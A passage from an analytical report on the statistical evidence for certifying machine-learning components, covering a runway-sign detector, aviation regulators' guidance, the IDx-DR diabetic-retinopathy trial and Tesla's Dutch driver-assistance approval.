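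Pai also argues that random errors lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on random errors describe the worst tolerable behaviour. This is less convincing, because the network that fails in low sun lies between the same extremes and meets the per-image requirement, yet misses far more signs than random errors would. The argument holds only for a component that already meets the limit for whole signs, and it is unnecessary there.

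One of Pai's ten requirements could expose difficult signs earlier. It limits the share of misses within a window of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. A network that misses a sign in every image would exceed this limit. But taken literally, the requirement allows only two misses per window, and a network that misses 10% of images independently would exceed it in about 11% of windows.

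Pai names other gaps in the derivation. It assumes that the camera works and that no other object resembles a No Entry sign. It also leaves out false detections, and Pai accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Why generalisation bounds are often too loose

A network's generalisation error is its error rate over all the inputs it will meet in use. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no detector this rate equals the failure probability. A generalisation bound limits how far the rate can differ from the error rate on a dataset. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed camera-based systems for aircraft, studied such guarantees in two joint projects. In their report on the second, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, they list providing performance guarantees among the main challenges for neural networks in safety-critical uses.

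The simplest bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to a finished network and fresh test data:

***n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)**

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, δ is the permitted probability that the difference is larger, and *n* is the number of independent samples. Pai chooses an ε of 0.012, half the distance between the required 10% and the tolerable 12.4%, and a δ of 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. Twelve images from one approach are not 12 independent samples, so the developer needs far more than 26,393 frames.

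The inequality is pessimistic because it has to hold for every possible distribution of errors. Pai suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one instead, which reduces the number to about 6,800 for an error rate near 10%. The difference is much greater for rare errors. Hoeffding's inequality requires 380 million approaches to measure the miss rate for whole signs to within 0.0001 at the same δ. The failure-free test rule requires about 35,000 approaches to show at 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 0.0002.

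A bound based on the training data is far looser still. Training selects a network precisely because it does well on the training images, so good results on those images prove little. The bound therefore has to cover every network that training could have produced. If there are *K* of them, the union bound from probability theory changes the formula to:

**ε = √( ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*n*) )**

A fairly small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 8 bits, has 2 to the power of 8,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. With a million independent training images, ε is about 1.67. This guarantees only that the true error rate is within 167 percentage points of the measured one, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing ε to 0.012 would take about 19 billion images.

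Pai suggests that the simpler formula could also determine the size of the training set, but it does not apply there because it lacks the term for *K*. Researchers have derived tighter bounds from other measures of a network's complexity. A developer who can collect fresh test images usually gets a stronger guarantee from testing on them than from these bounds, with much simpler mathematics.

### ACAS X and simulated encounters

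Aviation has already accepted safety logic that no programmer wrote as rules. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and a computer worked out which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The systems store the results in large tables of numbers, which a reviewer cannot check line by line against a specification. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published the first ACAS X standard in 2018.

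Part of the evidence came from a very large number of encounters simulated using models of real air traffic. Analysts compared how often aircraft nearly collided when they had the system and when they didn't. For example, if the system reduces simulated near-collisions from 1,000 to 50, the risk ratio is 0.05. This ratio is an average, so the developers also searched for individual encounters where the system gave poor advice and adjusted its logic.

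The ACAS X precedent is of limited help to developers of learned components. ACAS X uses a few quantities, such as height difference and climb rate, that engineers can simulate fairly well. A sign detector uses camera images, where differences between simulation and reality are harder to rule out, as the safe.trAIn project found. The ACAS X tables also come from an explicit model, not from training images that could be mislabelled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) uses airborne collision avoidance as a test case for EASA's newer guidance.

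### What EASA asks for

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote the definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It requires confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the component reaches a specified level of performance with sufficient generalisation and robustness. The definition therefore requires evidence about both the process and the finished model, much as ONR's two legs do for nuclear software.

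The guidance divides this into numbered objectives. Developers must define data quality requirements and check the data against them, measure performance on independent datasets, and show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. Objective LM-04 requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet it by combining extensive testing on difficult data with theoretical analysis, which is sensible because the theory alone guarantees little.

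EASA also commissioned research on how to meet these objectives. The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) presents the results on generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data.

The second issue of the guidance, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. For now, EASA intends to accept only learned components below assurance levels A and B, trained offline on labelled data. A sign detector that only warns the crew, at level D, would be within these limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being a small part of a larger system does not lower a learned component's assurance level.

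On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). It expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

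In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests questions that an authority could put to an applicant. Two are directly relevant to the sign detector. One is whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and the other is how that evidence is linked to the safety assessment. Pai's derivation shows the link in unusual detail but does not establish whether the evidence covers those conditions.

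### The FAA and a network that suggests cruising heights

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Initial approvals will be for learned AI, starting with low-criticality functions. Where existing methods do not suffice, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance in a project-specific issue paper.

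Collins Aerospace obtained such an agreement for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence, but did not relax the assurance requirements for the network. (Cofer, one of the three authors who report this, works for Collins.)

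The approval covers a method of showing compliance for an easy case, because the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, and testers should be able to use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for almost any input. EDF had a similar advantage when it compared a new nuclear controller with the existing one. Runway-sign detection lacks this advantage because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every image of a taxiway.

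According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence for six characteristics of the deployed model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Expected error and confidence both measure average performance. The behaviour, sensitivity and data requirements come closer to systematic capability, because the developer must look for conditions in which the model fails to meet them.

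### The joint standard, still in draft

EASA and the FAA normally rely on shared industry standards, such as DO-178C for software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard to set out industry best practice for machine-learning products.

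SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given at an FAA meeting, outlines the draft standard. The first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen. It goes up to level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes information security and human factors.

The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It attributes random failures only to the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors. But it also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible only if a model counts as correct when it meets its requirements, including those that permit errors. A sign detector that misses 10% of images would then be correct under Pai's per-image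 requirement, even if all its misses were on the same few signs. Requirements that also cover whole signs and difficult conditions could rule out such a detector.

A model can also qualify with open problem reports, which record known faults that remain at approval. Aviation already has this procedure for conventional software. The safe.trAIn project had to invent something similar for trains with its "Section 2½".

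EASA has worried mainly about whether the draft would be ready in time for the European rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed model. The usual difficulty with learned components is almost the reverse, because their developers tend to provide test results but little evidence about the process.

Pai's work has informed the committee, which has been slow to finish the standard. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, a company with a sign detector has to agree on its evidence with each regulator separately.

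## Diagnostic software for eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and treatment works best if doctors find it early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, machine-learning software that detects the condition in photographs of the retina without a clinician reading them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

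The main evidence was the share of patients that the software classified correctly in a clinical trial, which is a measure of average performance. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which the manufacturer IDx funded. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an entry in a database of FDA decisions, reproduces the agency's decision summary.

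### What the trial measured

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and anyone who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software reported whether it had detected "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

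Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears. IDx set the targets for both in advance, after discussing them with the FDA:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Performance threshold | 85% | 82.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
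| Observed rate | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Estimate from the planned model, with 95% interval | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues conclude that the software exceeded both thresholds. The sensitivity estimate was above the 85% threshold, but the lower end of its confidence interval was below it. The trial formally tested whether sensitivity was above 75%, and clearly showed that it was. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%, the software would have had to detect the disease in about 180 of the 198 patients who had it, instead of 173.

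### Why this is stronger than a score on old images

Most developers first test their software on existing images. IDx did too, and an almost identical version of its software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. In the clinics, the software missed about 13% of disease cases rather than 3%. Four features of a good prospective trial help to prevent such overestimates.

Whoever assembles a retrospective test set must choose the images, and clear images of obvious cases are the easiest to find. Consecutive enrolment, in which a clinic enrols every eligible patient in order of arrival, gives staff little chance to select. Abràmoff and colleagues do not describe their enrolment as consecutive, and partway through the trial they began seeking out patients with high blood sugar to get enough cases of disease. Among the analysed patients, 32% of those recruited this way had the disease,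 compared with 19% of the others. The planned statistical model corrected the specificity for this difference but not the sensitivity.

The trial also had an independent reference standard. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera, and three experienced readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's results. In the laboratory test, experts had graded the same pictures that the software received, so disease outside the frame or invisible in a flat image could not count as a miss.

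Locking the software before a trial prevents the developer from adjusting it to the test. An outside contractor locked IDx-DR before its trial and held the images and results, which IDx could not access until the data were final.

The last feature is a hypothesis stated beforehand. With a retrospective dataset, a developer can try several thresholds, disease definitions or patient subsets and report the best result. Here the statistical plan was final before the analysis, and success required ruling out both low values in the table.

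### Patients behind the average

Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 73 are missing from the accuracy figures. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them, and the software rejected the other 33 because their image quality was too poor. The decision summary elsewhere gives these numbers as 35 and 38. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of the analysed participants.

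Black patients made up 47% of the missing patients but 28% of those analysed. A direct comparison of these shares suggests that chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand trials, yet both accounts report no significant difference in race between the two groups.

A rejected image is a fairly safe failure if the clinic follows the label's instruction to retest or refer the patient immediately. Even if the ten diseased patients among the 33 counted as misses, sensitivity would be 83%, and its lower bound of about 77.5% would still rule out 75%.

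Among the participants analysed, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, lens condition or clinic on sensitivity. Specificity was higher in people over 65. These comparisons could have missed fairly large differences. The trial analysed 231 Black participants, so perhaps 55 had the disease. If the software had detected it in 48 of those 55, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 76% to 94%. The trial analysed only 12 Asian participants, of whom perhaps three had the disease.

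The breakdown by severity is more reassuring. The software found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 136 of the other 160, who had milder disease. Most of the patients it missed were therefore among the mildest cases it was meant to find. The person detector's errors were also clustered, but the people it missed were wheelchair users at dusk, who were in immediate danger.

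The software's performance on rare presentations remains uncertain. It found all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, but by the failure-free test rule this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%. The trial was not designed to measure performance on other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. The label warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma.

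### Errors that recur, and new cameras

If misses were independent, two tests in a row would miss only about 1.6% of diseased patients. A smaller study for the FDA gives a reason to doubt that they are independent. Three operators photographed 24 participants ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. For 23 participants, every usable set of images produced the same answer, and for the other, nine out of ten answers agreed.

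The FDA wanted this consistency because a diagnosis should not depend on who operates the camera. But the consistency also suggests that if the software misses the disease in a patient once, it will probably miss it again when the same patient is retested later that day. As with the nine frames of Fraunhofer's person detector, repeating a test under the same conditions adds little evidence.

Both cameras were the Topcon NW400, the only model for which the FDA authorised IDx-DR. A different camera changes the images, and its effect is hard to predict. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a lung nodule detector whose sensitivity was 65% on one maker's scanners and 69% on another's.

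When the manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new prospective trial at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

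### What the FDA reviewed besides the trial

Besides the trial results, IDx submitted a hazard analysis, software requirements, design documents, test reports and a list of unresolved faults. The FDA concluded that this documentation was sufficient evidence that the software performed safely and effectively. It then required similar evidence for later devices of the same type, along with operator training and clinical tests under the expected conditions of use.

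This resembles the process evidence that IEC 61508 requires for systematic capability, but the FDA weighed the device's benefits against its risks instead of assigning a grade or a numerical failure target.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document, sets out what the agency would like to see for AI devices in general. It defines AI bias as a tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable, way", which is close to the definition of a systematic failure. Its main recommendations on statistical evidence are:

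| Subject | What the draft recommends |
|---|---|
| Data independence | Keep the test data away from the developers and generally collect them at different sites from the training data |
| Subgroups | Report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and equipment, including camera brand |
| Confidence intervals | Give one for every performance estimate, and allow for repeated measurements of the same patient |
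| Rejected images | Check whether the quality filter discards difficult cases, and recalculate as if the model had failed on all of them |
| Monitoring | Watch for changes in patients, inputs and users that could reduce performance after release |

The draft also states that a point estimate alone is generally not acceptable in the main analysis. By that standard, IDx-DR's result is evidence against a sensitivity of 75%, but comparing the result with 85% is not enough.

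The guidance sets weaker requirements for subgroups. A manufacturer needs enough patients for a statistically sound result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, it should include "reasonable numbers" of patients from the subgroup. A manufacturer could therefore follow the guidance and still know very little about how its software performs in a small subgroup.

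Monitoring is often optional as well. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in these applications. It may require a plan for a new type of device or as a condition of approval for a high-risk device.

None of this is binding, and the document was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

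### Changes agreed in advance

A trial provides evidence for one version of the software. The FDA authorised IDx-DR with a protocol that defines how large a change must be before the manufacturer has to submit a new application. The agency has since introduced a more permissive arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, and its current final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

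Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the manufacturer uses such a plan to describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application.

The plan has the same advantage as a hypothesis stated before a trial, because the manufacturer commits to a test before it knows how the new version will perform. This protection depends on the quality of the test. A retrained network may have higher average sensitivity but still miss some patients whom the old version found, and a test of average sensitivity alone would not reveal this. If the manufacturer uses the same test set for every update, it may also gradually fit the software to that set.

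Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

### How much evidence manufacturers publish

IDx-DR is unusually well documented. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024:

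| Clinical performance study | Devices | Later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 (56%) | 2.6% |
| None | 218 (24%) | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 (20%) | 7.2% |

Devices without a study were recalled at about three times the rate of devices with one, but much of the gap may come from other differences between the devices. After adjusting for these, Ren and colleagues estimated a typical device's chance of being recalled within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. Recalls also occur for many reasons besides wrong diagnoses.

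Published details are even scarcer. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% gave the patients' race or ethnicity. For radiology products on sale, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that 77 of 545 validation studies gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and its results. Manufacturers may have shown regulators more than they published, but a hospital usually cannot tell from the public record whether a product works for its own patients.

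### When a miss can wait a year

IDx-DR's miss rate of about 0.13 would be too high even for SIL 1 if it were treated as a probability of failure on demand. The FDA nevertheless considered the risk from missed cases low. It reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, that later screenings can find missed cases, and that patients should still see an eye specialist as usual.

A second test a year after a missed diagnosis is valuable because the disease may by then have progressed to a stage that the software finds more reliably. A false alarm does little harm, since it leads to an eye examination that the patient should have had anyway.

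Whether the software's miss rate is acceptable also depends on what would happen without it. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Among 1,000 patients like those the trial recruited before it began seeking high-risk cases, about 194 would have the disease, and the software would miss about 25 of them. If half of the 194 would see no specialist without the software, about 97 would go undiagnosed. By contrast, a light barrier around a robot arm already stops the machine for everybody, so replacing it with a learned detector that missed one person in eight would increase the danger.

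The FDA has begun to discuss such differences explicitly for generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported this proposal. IDx-DR acts independently, but its errors usually leave time for correction, whereas a function that stops a machine or a train has no clinician to catch its errors and no time to correct them.

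Poor attendance makes the software useful, but it also weakens the FDA's argument about repeat screening. A patient who takes "not detected" as an all-clear and skips the next appointment does not get a second chance at detection, and the trial did not track how many patients came back.

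## Tesla's driver-assistance approval in the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route on motorways and in towns. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and take over immediately if the system makes a mistake. On 10 April 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for use in the Netherlands. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving.

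As with IDx-DR, the developer mainly presented evidence of average performance, and the safety argument relies on people to limit the harm from errors, though a driver has only seconds to do so.

### Rules written for a different kind of system

UN Regulation 171 applies to systems that help with steering and speed while a driver stays in charge. In a conventional system, one part detects the surroundings, another plans a path and a third operates the controls. Tesla's system is end-to-end, meaning a single large network turns sensor data directly into control signals.

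In their presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) of the RDW explain why such a network may not meet every requirement. Developers sometimes cannot hold it to a specific limit in practice, and traditional tests depend on repeatable behaviour, which it may not show. Tesla adds in *Article 39*, its public evidence file, that the network learns to imitate good human driving and chooses its path by probabilistic optimisation, which does not fit rules written for deterministic systems.

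Tesla asked for five exemptions:

| What the system would be allowed to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on highways, without asking for hands on the wheel | Lane changes, driver fatigue, emergency braking |
| Do the same on other roads | Collision rates, lane changes, city test routes |
| Start a manoeuvre even if the driver has just received an attention warning | Lane changes, where drivers look |
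| Corner with more sideways acceleration than the regulation permits | Sideways acceleration |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to match other traffic | Speeds of surrounding cars |

Only some of these conflicts arise from the use of a neural network. A conventional system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel in town, or that exceeded the speed limit, would also need an exemption. RDW notes that Ford obtained an exemption for hands-off driving on motorways.

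The exemptions come under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the rules it wants to depart from, and present test results that prove that they do. If it does all three, the authority must grant the approval.

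Tesla approached RDW in late 2024. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, RDW first identifies conflicts with existing rules and defines the exemptions. It then assesses the manufacturer's data and studies and verifies them through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. It also audits the company's safety management and reviews its safety concept. As at Sizewell B, the assessment covers both the developer's process and the finished product.

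### Collisions in the North American fleet

The largest study in Tesla's file compares collision rates using the incidence rate ratio (IRR):

**IRR = (collisions with the system / miles with it) ÷ (collisions without it / miles without it)**

From January to October 2025, Teslas using the system on North American highways had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, or 0.118 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million miles. The rate was 45% lower with the system.

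Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The table compares major collisions per million miles on four types of road. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets in towns, and local access roads are mostly residential.

| Road | System, North America | Manual, North America | IRR | Manual, Europe | IRR against Europe |
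|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.252 | 0.57 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.454 | 0.84 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.96 |

With *a* collisions in one group and *b* in the other, a 95% interval for the ratio is approximately:

**ln(IRR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)**

For arterials, with 29 and 1,153 collisions, this gives a range of 0.22 to 0.45 after converting back from logarithms. Chance alone therefore poorly explains the lower rates in North America. The interval does not account for other differences between the two groups.

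The comparison with Europe is much less favourable. On highways and local access roads, the system in North America had about the same rate of major collisions as manual driving in Europe. Tesla nevertheless summarises the results as better than European manual driving in every point estimate. Tesla can reasonably argue that European roads are safer, so matching the European rate on American roads is an achievement. But this supports Tesla's case only if the European version of the system drives as well as the American one.

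Tesla counts a collision against the system if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The rule is sensible because otherwise a collision would not count if the driver took over at the last moment.

The definitions of a collision are less suitable for assessing the safety of people outside the car. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off a restraint. Hitting an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows a two-tonne car by only about 2 km/h, so neither count includes the collision unless a restraint fires. A system that consistently failed to detect wheelchair users at dusk could therefore have excellent collision figures.

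Averages over the year also combine different software versions. In October 2025, the last month of data, the system had 1.16 major collisions per million miles on local access roads, up from 0.53 in the previous quarter and slightly above the manual-driving rate of 1.03. The October figure comes from only 15 collisions, so the increase may be due to chance. But Tesla was moving to a new software version around that time, and a yearly average is a poor way to detect a bad update.

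### Near-collisions, lane changes and speed

Collisions are rare, so Tesla also counted events that often precede them. The most useful is automatic emergency braking, which activates when a crash is imminent. In North America, activations were 73% to 84% less frequent with the system than in manual driving. The European figures are more relevant but come from far fewer miles:

| Road in Europe | Activations with the system | Rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles |
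|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4 | 7.6 | 113 |
| Arterial | 1 | 6.7 | 304 |
| Urban collector | 27 | 119 | 454 |
| Local access | 37 | 683 | 654 |

The system had no advantage on local access roads, although Tesla's summary elsewhere refers to reductions on all types of road. The drivers also differed, since Tesla's trained operators supervised the system while ordinary customers drove the other cars. A further problem arises if the emergency braking uses the same cameras as the network, because an obstacle that both fail to recognise causes no activation.

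The system also braked, accelerated and cornered hard less often. To support the exemption on cornering, Tesla says that the system rarely exceeds a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², but on North American roads other than highways it did so 365 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every three miles. The rate for manual driving was more than twice as high.

For lane changes, Tesla compared drivers using the system with manual drivers who had the same hardware and had enabled the system in their cars, which removes some differences between the groups. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with the system, compared with 528 in 106 million manual ones, an IRR of 0.01. Assessors should be cautious about such a small ratio, because the IRR for all minor highway collisions was 0.48 and drivers may well make the difficult lane changes themselves.

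In 2.5% of the system's lane changes, the driver had received an attention warning in the preceding seven seconds. That amounts to about 13 million lane changes in two months, though Tesla calls it rare. These are the cases that matter for the third exemption, and an average over all lane changes does not show how safe these were.

Tesla also reports that on highways, the driver-monitoring camera detected signs of fatigue a third as often with the system as without it. In Europe, operators looked in a relevant direction before 92% of right lane changes with the system and 81% in manual driving. Tesla had trained these operators, so the result may not apply to an owner who has used the system every day for six months.

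For the speed exemption, Tesla examined 680 moments in Europe when the system was driving above the detected speed limit. In 98% of them, it was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. Each sample had to include at least one other vehicle, so the study does not cover speeding on an empty road.

### No collisions in 793,000 miles

Tesla states that its operators drove the system for more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that was due to its performance. By the failure-free rule for continuous operation, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is:

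**3 / 793,000 miles ≈ 3.8 collisions per million miles**

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about 0.28 major and 0.89 minor collisions per million miles in Europe, or 1.17 in total. The upper bound on the system's collision rate is more than three times that total. At the manual rate, 793,000 miles of driving would produce 0.9 collisions on average, with about a 39% chance of none. The absence of collisions is therefore compatible with a system that is safer than manual driving, equally safe, or less safe, with up to three times the manual collision rate.

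Showing with 95% confidence that the system is no worse would take about 2.6 million miles without any collision. Showing the same for major collisions alone would take about 10.5 million miles without a major collision.

The detailed section of the file gives a higher total of 993,940 miles, which lowers the bound to 3.0 but doesn't change the conclusion. The comparison could also be unfair, because the manual rates include collisions regardless of blame, while the phrase "due to" its performance may exclude some. But Tesla's detailed table lists no collisions of any kind, so this may not matter.

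The same table lists 1.95 million miles that operators drove manually in Europe to collect training data, again without a collision. Ordinary customers would have had about 2.3 collisions over that distance. The operators may be careful drivers, so a collision-free record with the system switched on provides little evidence about the network.

### Scenario tests in six cities

Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. The network had not been trained on these routes, which Tesla designed to include many difficult junctions, roundabouts, cycle lanes and tram crossings. Each encounter with a road feature counted as one test. The system passed if it handled the encounter safely and legally, and failed if the safety driver had to take over.

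The system failed 2,267 of about 233,000 tests, or roughly 1%. Tesla reports no safety-critical events. The cars covered about 22,900 km, so the system failed about one test every 10 km, though a single takeover at a junction with traffic lights may count as more than one failure. The routes were safe with an attentive driver, but the system alone would have made an unsafe or illegal move several times on a typical run.

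The number of tests also overstates the amount of independent evidence. The cars completed 611 runs over six routes, so they passed perhaps 2,000 different road features about a hundred times each. This is like the nuclear tester running the same transient repeatedly with trivial variations.

The repetition is useful for another reason, which is that it shows where failures recur:

| Feature | Failed | Tests | Failure rate |
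|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 2,267 | 233,021 | 1.0% |
| Traffic lights | 846 | 34,024 | 2.5% |
| Highway exits | 51 | 861 | 5.9% |
| Stop signs | 191 | 2,707 | 7.1% |
| Bus lanes to avoid | 95 | 1,329 | 7.1% |

The daytime results appear to list the six cities separately, without names. In one city the system failed at highway exits in 26 of 113 tests, while in the other five it passed all 507. That city's route seems to have had a single exit, where the system failed on almost a quarter of its attempts. In another city it failed to avoid bus lanes in 58 of 291 tests. These were nearly all the daytime bus-lane failures in the study.

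These are systematic failures, which the overall pass rate of 99% does not reveal. The tables are the closest thing in Tesla's file to the evidence that systematic capability requires, because an engineer can use them to decide where to look for causes. Tesla does not explain in the study why the failures cluster or say whether it has corrected them.

### Drivers who choose when to switch it on

An observational comparison can mislead if people use a system mainly where driving is easy. Tesla's figures show this selection effect. In North America, 63% of miles driven with the system were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Across all roads, the system had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving, but the reduction is 48% when its collision rates are applied to the manual drivers' mix of roads.

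Tesla avoids this error by reporting each type of road separately. But it acknowledges that the fleet studies do not control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It says readers should treat the results as associations, not as proof that the system causes fewer collisions.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the collision rate is 0.2 per million miles in easy conditions and 1.0 in difficult ones, and the system makes no difference to either. Drivers use it for journeys that are 90% easy, while manual driving is only 60% easy:

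| | Easy miles | Difficult miles | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 90% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Manual | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |

The IRR is 0.54, about the same as Tesla's figure for highways, even though the system in the example has no benefit. Tesla's owner's manual warns that rain, snow, fog, direct sun and low light can significantly degrade performance. If a driver heeds that warning and switches the system off in fog, those dangerous miles count as manual driving.

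Selection may not explain all of Tesla's results. The ratio of 0.31 on arterials would require a stronger selection effect than the one in the example, and the system had lower rates of both major and minor collisions on all four types of road. A randomised trial, in which chance decided who could use the system on which days, would separate the two explanations, as would a comparison that matched journeys by weather, traffic and time of day.

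Because drivers supervise the system, its collision rate reflects their performance as well as the network's, and nobody knows how many collisions they prevented. Tesla argues that this combined performance is the right thing to measure because the system always has a driver, and that judging the system only on its manoeuvres would mischaracterise its design. That is fair for predicting collisions on Dutch roads. But the fleet figures cannot support a claim about the network alone, and they would stop applying if drivers became less attentive as they grew used to the system.

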